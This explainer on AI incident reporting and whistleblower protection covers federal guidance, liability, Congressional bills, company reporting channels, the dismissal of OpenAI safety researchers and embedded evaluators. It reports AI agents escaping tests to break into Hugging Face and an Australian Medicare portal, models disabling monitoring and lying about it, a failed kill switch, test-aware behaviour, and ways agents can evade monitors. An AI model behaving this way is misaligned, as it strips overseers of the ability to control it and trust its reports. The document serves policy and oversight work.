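| Parties whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even on the way to another target | Notice, plus timelines and transcripts for their security staff |
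| CISA, law enforcement and other authorities | Any report that existing law requires |
| CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | A voluntary account of the control incident or near miss |
| Other developers, testing firms and infrastructure providers | Lessons learned |
| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The agencies want the voluntary account to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not just on which systems it compromised. In the Hugging Face case, details of the security holes would have helped Hugging Face most, but Google and Anthropic, whose models had done similar things, would have learned more from an explanation of why the agents left their test.

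Timelines and transcripts would have helped in Australia too. A transcript would have shown immediately that an agent had already been inside the Medicare portal, which OpenAI's email didn't make clear. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI has since apologised to Australia and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

The agencies also advise developers to open a channel for receiving reports of control incidents from outsiders. The owner of an affected system may notice a strange agent before the agent's developer does, as Hugging Face did.

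The Mitiga executive complains that the guidance overlooks the victims, who were not training or testing an agent when one reached them. This is only partly fair, since the agencies do tell developers to notify victims. But the guidance gives little help to a hospital deciding what to do after it receives such a notice.

Companies may also be wary of the NSA, one of the recipients. Anthropic, for example, might reasonably hesitate to volunteer information about its near misses to an agency that reportedly wanted export controls on Anthropic's models even before Fable 5 came out.

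NIST plans more guidance. On 2 November, it published the findings of its May workshop in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk reports that NIST may split its main guide to incident response in two, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Either part could cover jailbreaks. NIST also plans to study what information companies need to share and report, but it has set no deadlines.

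### How a candid report can be used against a company

A company that follows the federal practices will create a lot of evidence. The agencies advise it to keep the model's weights and records of the agent's reasoning and of the actions its controls blocked. They also advise it to write down what went wrong, why it is safe to resume and how much risk remains before restarting an agent.

Suppose a developer's agent nearly escapes from a test in March. Managers restart it in April and write a memo accepting a small chance that it will escape. In May the agent gets into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers would want the April memo more than almost any other document, because it shows that the company foresaw the danger and went ahead. A developer that kept no records would be harder to sue but would learn much less from the March near miss.

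Legal privilege protects many communications between a client and its lawyers, and lawyers can sometimes use it to keep an internal investigation out of court. National Law Review notes that the agencies don't address privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. Doing so makes sense for the company, but it may conflict with the advice to send timelines and transcripts to the victim, because sharing a privileged document with outsiders can end the protection.

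Ignoring the practices also carries a legal risk. National Law Review expects them, though voluntary, to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. A court might then ask why a company that knew about them didn't follow them.

Criminal charges seem less likely when an AI agent acted on its own. Trump's June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional access, as Fischer and Presta explain, and it is hard to show that anyone at the developer intended a break-in that surprised them.

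Regulators are a more immediate worry for companies. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, although OpenAI may not have been required to report. A company's lawyers could conclude from this that its next report should be more detailed, or that it shouldn't send reports that aren't clearly required.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, helps lead the task force that is asking companies to report. The commission enforces consumer protection law, so a developer that reports a failure to the task force cannot be sure what the commission will do with that information.

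### The November offer of leniency

The task force discussed this problem on 12 November. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, reports that members considered how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to disclose security flaws and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Those operators include banks and energy companies, which are more likely to be victims of AI-powered attacks than to cause them.

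*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by Emergent, a company that sells AI software tools, describes a much broader offer. By its account, the task force advised agencies to limit, for 12 months and perhaps longer, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly thought that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on information sharing. The article dates the meeting to 14 November but also says it took place on a Thursday, which was the 12th.

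The difference matters to developers because, on CNA's account, a bank could safely report that somebody's agent had attacked it, but the agent's developer would have no new protection. CNA's account is safer to rely on because it comes from a spokesperson's statement. Both accounts could be true if the task force discussed both victims and developers, but a developer would be unwise to admit anything based on Emergent's account alone.

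Even the broader version would offer only limited protection. Advice from a task force doesn't change the law, and agencies may implement it differently or not at all. The advice wouldn't stop a hospital from suing or bind California's attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI. With a 12-month limit, a company that reports in the eleventh month would also need to know which date counts if the agency finishes investigating in the fourteenth.

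Congress may let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapse. The act helps businesses share information about digital threats with one another and with the government, and it protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. CNA reported in November that the act was due to expire in December.

The act is useful for some parts of an AI incident. A developer could warn other companies about a flaw that its agent had exploited, much as it would if a human hacker had exploited it. An explanation of why the agent looked for the flaw is less obviously information about a cyber threat. If the act expires, companies may become more cautious about sharing even the technical details, while the task force is asking them to share more.

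### Whether reporting should earn protection

The best argument for protection is that developers hold evidence nobody else can get. Regulators will probably never hear of a near miss that happened inside a closed test and hurt nobody unless the developer volunteers it. Protection might also make developers more willing to search old test logs. A developer that fears what it will find has a reason not to look, and late detection caused most of the known delays in 2026. Aviation regulators have long offered limited immunity for similar reasons.

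However, the threat of liability gives developers a reason to prevent incidents. A company could take more risks in its tests if it knew that promptly reporting a break-in would remove the penalty. If the protection extended to private lawsuits, victims might also lose their claim to compensation. Clayton himself took the position in October that a company whose product hacks a website is "responsible", which is hard to reconcile with a general amnesty.

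A narrower rule could meet both concerns. It would bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence, but let them pursue the conduct it describes using logs or testimony they obtained independently. US hospitals' reports about faulty medical devices already have similar protection. Companies that reported late or hid part of what happened should lose the protection.

Protection could also be stronger for near misses than for serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, meant for collective learning and prevention, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets a set definition. Strong protection suits information sharing, but it is harder to justify when an agent has entered a stranger's server, because the owner may be owed compensation.

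### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, 13 days after Anthropic took Fable 5 offline. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the bill would give developers seven days from discovery to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. The department would also decide which models the law covers and, after consulting developers and other experts, set the reporting thresholds.

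Unlike the state laws, Moran's bill covers dangerous capabilities, so a company might have to report before anyone was hurt. What it had to report would depend on the thresholds. Amazon's finding would qualify under the broader standard that officials seemed to apply in June, but not if the department adopted Anthropic's view that a jailbreak adds nothing when weaker models can do the same work.

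Anthropic would still have had the duty to report, since Amazon wasn't the developer. If Anthropic learned of the jailbreak on 11 June, its report would have been due on 18 June, six days after the government acted. The report would have given the department that issued the export controls a written account, but too late to inform the decision.

The bill's seven-day reporting deadline would have made more difference to the control incidents. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so it would have had to report it by 19 August if the breach met the threshold. The Commerce Department could then have alerted the Australian government three weeks before OpenAI told it on 10 September. The bill would work better if developers also had to tell the victim.

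A narrower Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The duty would be a condition of doing business with the Pentagon, so it would not cover developers that don't supply the military.

The most disputed question is whether federal law should override state law, which is known as pre-emption. Podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill, which he attributes to Anthropic, that would bar states from requiring AI companies to report incidents, publish safety plans or undergo independent evaluations. Wiblin thinks the bill would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

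Wiblin strongly criticises the draft, while Anthropic's head of federal affairs has published a long defence of it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the pre-emption language. The changes Wiblin reports would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches (ways to shut a model down in an emergency), but neither change would clearly restore the states' power to require incident reports.

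There is a reasonable case for a single national rule, because developers would send one report to one recipient, and federal agencies know far more about cyberattacks than a state disaster office does. But that case depends on having a federal duty to replace the state ones. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, their narrow duties would end and developers would have only voluntary guidance.

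California can already avoid duplicate reports without pre-emption by accepting a federal standard about as strict as its own. The October practices probably don't qualify. They define a control incident more broadly than California does in most respects, but they leave out events that California covers, such as a death resulting from stolen model weights. Michael's standards might qualify if they cover those events and set a deadline.

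Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a newer outline for federal legislation on 30 November. The proposals listed in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* mainly concern testing models and slowing their development. They include placing independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside AI companies. Such an evaluator might notice an incident that managers had decided not to report, but the law would have to specify whether she could tell the government.

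Members will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. In the next Congress, Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win very large majorities in both parties, though he is less sure of this than of support for measures against China. Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto a bill. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so if 250 House Democrats and 56 Democratic senators voted in favour, 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

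## Raising a concern from inside an AI company

Most official channels for AI incidents depend on a developer deciding to report something. An employee who thinks her company is about to make a mistake, or is hiding one, usually has to start with the company itself. OpenAI has published its whole policy for handling such concerns, and Anthropic has published part of its own. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) keep most of theirs private but have described them in surveys.

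### From a manager to the board

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that a new model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she should normally discuss this with colleagues first, for example in a launch or safety meeting, because judging such a problem takes a lot of background knowledge. If she is uncomfortable doing that, or nobody acts, she can go to the Compliance team. She can also use its hotline, the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance ask her questions without learning who she is.

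Compliance consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, it may leave the decision to them. Otherwise it can pass the concern to senior executives, the Safety Advisory Group (which advises those executives on the risks of new models), or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The engineer can't count on reaching the board. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and found neither an appeal process nor a direct path to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its executives' power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

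OpenAI handles misconduct differently from "AI safety concerns". If the engineer's manager had deliberately skipped a required test, that would be misconduct. An investigator would gather documents and interview people. OpenAI would aim to acknowledge the report within two business days and send an update within 30 days. If the manager ran the test but the engineer thought it was too weak, that would be a safety concern. OpenAI doesn't treat its review of such concerns as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

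The difference makes sense because an honest disagreement about a test isn't an offence. But some of the most dangerous mistakes will be honest ones, and a deadline for answering the engineer would be a small burden on OpenAI. Both AIWI and the Future of Life Institute credit OpenAI for its deadlines, although these appear only in the policy's section on misconduct.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that officer. As chief science officer, Kaplan could be judging research he helped direct. Anthropic has since added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally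 whether something might be a breach. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its products and an open forum for suggesting safety improvements.

Some employees skip all of this and write directly to executives. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes messaging Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, in February 2026 about the company's government contracts. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and the employee did. Like the Amazon chief executive's call to the White House, this was ad hoc escalation, and it depends on employees being brave enough to write to senior executives.

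### What the five companies promise

The table compares the routes for raising AI safety concerns. The details for Google DeepMind and xAI come mainly from the companies' self-reported answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026.

| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymous? | Does the reporter hear back? | Outside disclosure |
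|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers, Compliance or the hotline; Compliance may involve a board committee | Yes, with two-way messages | When the review ends; no deadline for safety concerns | Free to contact authorities; leaking confidential information to the press is misconduct |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Yes, with two-way messages | No published deadline | Company says it protects this broadly |
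| Google DeepMind | Board, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | Yes | Acknowledgement in 7 days, updates in 30, outcome in 90 | Company says it protects this broadly, though some contracts limit public disclosure |
| Meta | AI rules still in development: governance staff, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | Planned for AI concerns | No published deadline | Staff have information on outside channels |
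| xAI | Manager, HR or general counsel | Yes, with no stated technical protection | No deadline | Protected only for reports to authorities |

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it fully protects outside disclosure when internal channels fail. The question gave journalists as an example, but OpenAI's published policy protects disclosure to the press only in the European Union, and only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public. The policy does protect reports to regulators, police and legislators, and employees don't have to tell OpenAI first.

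The Future of Life Institute scored the companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The top three are too close to rank with any confidence, and AIWI considers OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive. Companies scored zero on any point where they had provided no information, so xAI's unpublished policy may be better than its score. Google DeepMind scored zero for acknowledging reports within a week, although it had told the institute that it does so.

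All five scored zero for measuring whether their systems work. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many concerns employees raise, how often a company changes its plans as a result, or what happens to the people who speak up. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and, according to AIWI, has informally shared some information about its use during a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

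There is little survey evidence on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute looks for an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and it lists no such survey for any of the five companies. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know or understand their company's policy.

The best figures on the risk of retaliation come from finance. AIWI cites data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In 2021, 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company. The whistleblower had also done so in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented. If 75% of all SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, they would have been about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who hadn't. The true difference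 is uncertain, because the two figures cover different groups and a company can hardly retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. The company's own lawyers may handle the report, and they have to act in the company's interest.

### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. A description of how a company monitors its agents could help an attacker avoid the monitoring. Safety staff may also read users' conversations, which contain personal data. OpenAI's policy therefore treats leaks, copying documents to outside systems and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

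But these rules can also keep an employee from warning outsiders. If she can't take documents with her, she can give an outsider only her own account. Sometimes the danger is itself confidential, as when a company chooses a design that makes its model harder to monitor. She can hardly explain that problem without mentioning the design.

Many warnings can be given without revealing technical secrets. In 2022, Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this and admitted it only after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and journalists asked questions, according to *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*. The public learned that a company had skipped a safety step but learned nothing that would have helped anyone copy GPT-4.

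A non-disparagement agreement is harder to justify than a confidentiality agreement, because it forbids even criticism that reveals nothing secret. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

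That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, they asked companies to do four things:

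- stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence critics
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and other suitable bodies
- support open criticism
- stop retaliating against people who go public.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns that October. It now says that it uses non-disparagement clauses only when both sides agree not to criticise each other, and that its confidentiality clauses don't restrict reports to regulators. In July 2024, Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

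Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Meta engineer who is thinking about speaking publicly will know about the dispute, even though it isn't about a dangerous AI model.

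### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face.

All three researchers had been trying to preserve a way of monitoring AI models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people or software can check it for signs of misbehavior. The researchers had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable but much harder to monitor.

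According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the leak investigation began after a press article in September about OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff then asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and saw that some had set their chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically. The article says OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings about a week later and dismissed them.

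OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. The leaders said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Later that month the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports, but still gave no public details.

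The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

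Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism. On 10 September Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. No one has reported that OpenAI disciplined them for these posts. But the company was questioning them about the leak within weeks, so the posts don't settle whether it tolerates criticism.

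The disappearing messages don't show whether the researchers leaked secrets either. Someone leaking secrets would have reason to use them, but so would a careful person discussing computer security. The messages that might have cleared or incriminated the researchers may be gone.

OpenAI's critics also point to earlier dismissals. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 it fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had objected to a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

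Representative Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers, Common Dreams reported. Most outsiders who discussed the case believed the three researchers, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi. The researchers had undoubtedly raised safety concerns inside the company. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI thinks the researchers shared, so they can't say whether it was a warning, a trade secret or both.

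OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals and still have handled them badly. It could have told the researchers in writing which rule they broke, and when, without exposing any secrets to the public. Without a written account, their former colleagues can't tell which conversations with METR might get them fired, so the safest response is to talk to METR less.

The researchers' warnings about monitoring have also become harder to dismiss since OpenAI disclosed that its models had twice disabled monitoring systems. In one case, the model reportedly lied to the user about it.

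### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's safety culture was broken because the company fixed failures only after they happened. His examples included the Hugging Face break-in and an AI "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

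Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to hire people with that experience, and he thinks the companies need new science before they build much more capable models, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a model makes safe choices when no one is watching. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" in a reply quoted by thezvi.

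A hotline would have been little use to Robinson. His concern was OpenAI's culture, not a particular person breaking a particular rule, and a compliance team can't order a company to change its culture. He said he should have stayed and fought for that change, but that OpenAI was moving too fast for that to be feasible.

Robinson could make his case publicly without describing a secret model design, and there are no reports that OpenAI tried to stop him. That is an improvement on 2024, when Kokotajlo had to risk his shares to keep the right to criticise the company. But Robinson published his essay only after resigning, and an outsider's knowledge of a fast-moving company soon goes out of date.

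### Taking a concern to an embedded evaluator

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but have a different employer. In theory, a company employee could show them a problem without leaking it to the public or waiting for her managers to agree.

Anthropic announced the closest arrangement of this kind on 15 October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company says six METR staff have employee-like access and compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. Hindustan Times reports that the METR staff get office space, company hardware and internal tools.

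Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, with some exceptions, so an engineer who thinks a safety test was too weak can probably take her concern to METR's staff. But the exceptions include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. If she were worried about a new design that hides a model's reasoning, as the three OpenAI researchers were, she might have to leave out details of the design, the most important part of her concern.

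OpenAI began with a pilot in which one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings.

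In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far it hasn't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

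How much redactions matter depends on what they remove. Cutting the exact steps for switching off a monitor would protect OpenAI without hiding the fact that someone can switch it off, but cutting that fact too would defeat the purpose of the report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that when METR published an earlier assessment of an OpenAI model, METR said the company's review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. Assessors could make redactions easier to judge by always stating how much the company removed and whether they objected.

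It is less clear whether an OpenAI employee may approach an assessor on her own initiative. Employees may contact government authorities freely, but assessors aren't government authorities, and the January policy doesn't list them among the people who receive concerns. Sharing confidential information with third parties without authorisation is misconduct. An employee whose job includes working with METR has some authorisation, but so did Korbak. Anyone else would be wise to get written permission, but she may not want to ask for it if her concern is about her manager. Wang has said she worries that employees will be too afraid to tell the auditors what is really going on.

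OpenAI could remove much of that fear by naming the assessors in its policy as people any employee may contact about safety, and by listing what employees may not tell them. Both companies should also let employees tell an assessor that a restricted topic raises a safety problem, without describing the topic. The assessor could then ask the company for access, and report publicly if the company refused.

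## Legal protection for employees who report

A company that promises not to punish employees who raise concerns also decides whether it has kept that promise, so an employee who disagrees needs a law she can sue under. In most of the United States, a private employer may dismiss someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts.

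Many dangerous model behaviours break no law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might escape their test and reach Hugging Face, and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws cover only reports of legal violations. New York's general whistleblower law is an exception and can cover reports of a danger to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

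### How a retaliation claim works

Suppose a company dismisses a tester three weeks after she reports a dangerous flaw in a model. To win a retaliation claim, she must be covered by the law, which may protect employees but not contractors. Her report must also concern something the law specifies, such as a crime or a serious danger, although she usually needs only a reasonable belief that it was real. Finally, she must have reported it to a recipient listed in the law, because even an accurate report to someone else may not be protected.

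The tester then has to connect the report to her dismissal. Employers rarely put such a motive in writing, so many whistleblower laws split the burden of proof. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It might produce poor performance reviews from before her report.

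If she wins, the remedy may be her old job, lost pay, damages or legal fees, depending on the law.

### Who can use California's SB 53

SB 53 goes further than most state laws because it protects some warnings about dangers that aren't illegal. However, it protects these warnings only when they come from a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

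Nobody yet knows how many employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts could limit coverage to a few members of a safety team or extend it to a large share of the staff. The employee section defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the company's reporting duty does, and it includes thefts of model weights that cause only property loss, so a security engineer who guards the weights could argue that she is covered.

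Other employees can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations. An accountant could report that her company had hidden a critical safety incident or made false statements about its safety framework, because SB 53 makes both illegal. She couldn't rely on section 1102.5 if she reported a danger that broke no law. Neither section covers contractors or outside evaluators, although AI companies often use them to test models.

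SB 53 protects covered employees who report only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Safety researchers can rarely calculate whether an unprecedented event would exceed the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so they may not know whether they are protected until a court decides.

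SB 53 also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. In June 2026, officials feared that people would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems. An Anthropic employee who shared that fear would probably have had no protection for reporting it as a catastrophic risk.

Under California's SB 53, a covered employee may report to her superiors, to another covered employee with authority to investigate, to the state attorney general or to a "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even if the danger is imminent.

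### Proof, remedies and the anonymous channel

SB 53 uses the split burden of proof. It also lets a judge order temporary relief while the case continues, which could keep an employee in her job. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. According to the text on FindLaw, an appeal doesn't suspend the order.

Lawyers disagree about whether employees can claim damages under California's AI whistleblower law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees can seek damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and a proper deadline for suing. The law's employee section mentions only court orders and legal fees,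 but it preserves remedies under other state laws. An employee would probably have to use one of those laws to claim damages.

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that fails to report an incident. The cost of a lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than the retaliation fine.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except those accused in the report. OpenAI's own policy sets no deadline for answering safety concerns, but an employee there could insist on monthly updates if her concern were serious enough to qualify.

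Anonymity may offer little protection if only a dozen people can use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use it, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she lacks reasonable cause, the company could accept her report, work out who sent it and punish her, and she might have no claim under SB 53's employee section.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An early draft (California Legislature, 2025) would have opened the anonymous channel to any employee, but it set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The final law therefore covers fewer employees but has a somewhat lower casualty threshold.

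### The European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields, such as product safety. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive still doesn't cover dangers that break no law, but the AI Act makes more dangers illegal. It requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so an employee who sees managers ignoring a dangerous capability can often report a suspected breach.

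The directive covers contractors, former staff and people working for suppliers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. SB 53 doesn't protect relatives. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious omission in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge reports within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee can instead go straight to a public authority. If she is then demoted or otherwise harmed at work, the law presumes retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. In California, by contrast, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision.

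The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee can go to a newspaper if she has reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action in time. She can go directly to a newspaper if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it.

In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous, write in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) describe the tool as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, though two of them advised on setting it up.

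An engineer in San Francisco could send a report through the tool, but the directive probably wouldn't stop her American employer from dismissing her, because it applies through the national laws of EU countries.

### What securities law adds

Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a superior, a federal agency or Congress.

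The Sarbanes-Oxley Act might protect an employee who reports that a listed developer misled its investors about a dangerous capability. For example, the company might have told investors that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, when a researcher had test results showing that it could. The Act wouldn't help her if the company had never said anything about the subject, because a dangerous capability isn't in itself fraud.

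The act's protection depends heavily on who counts as an employee. Of the first 1,600 cases, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

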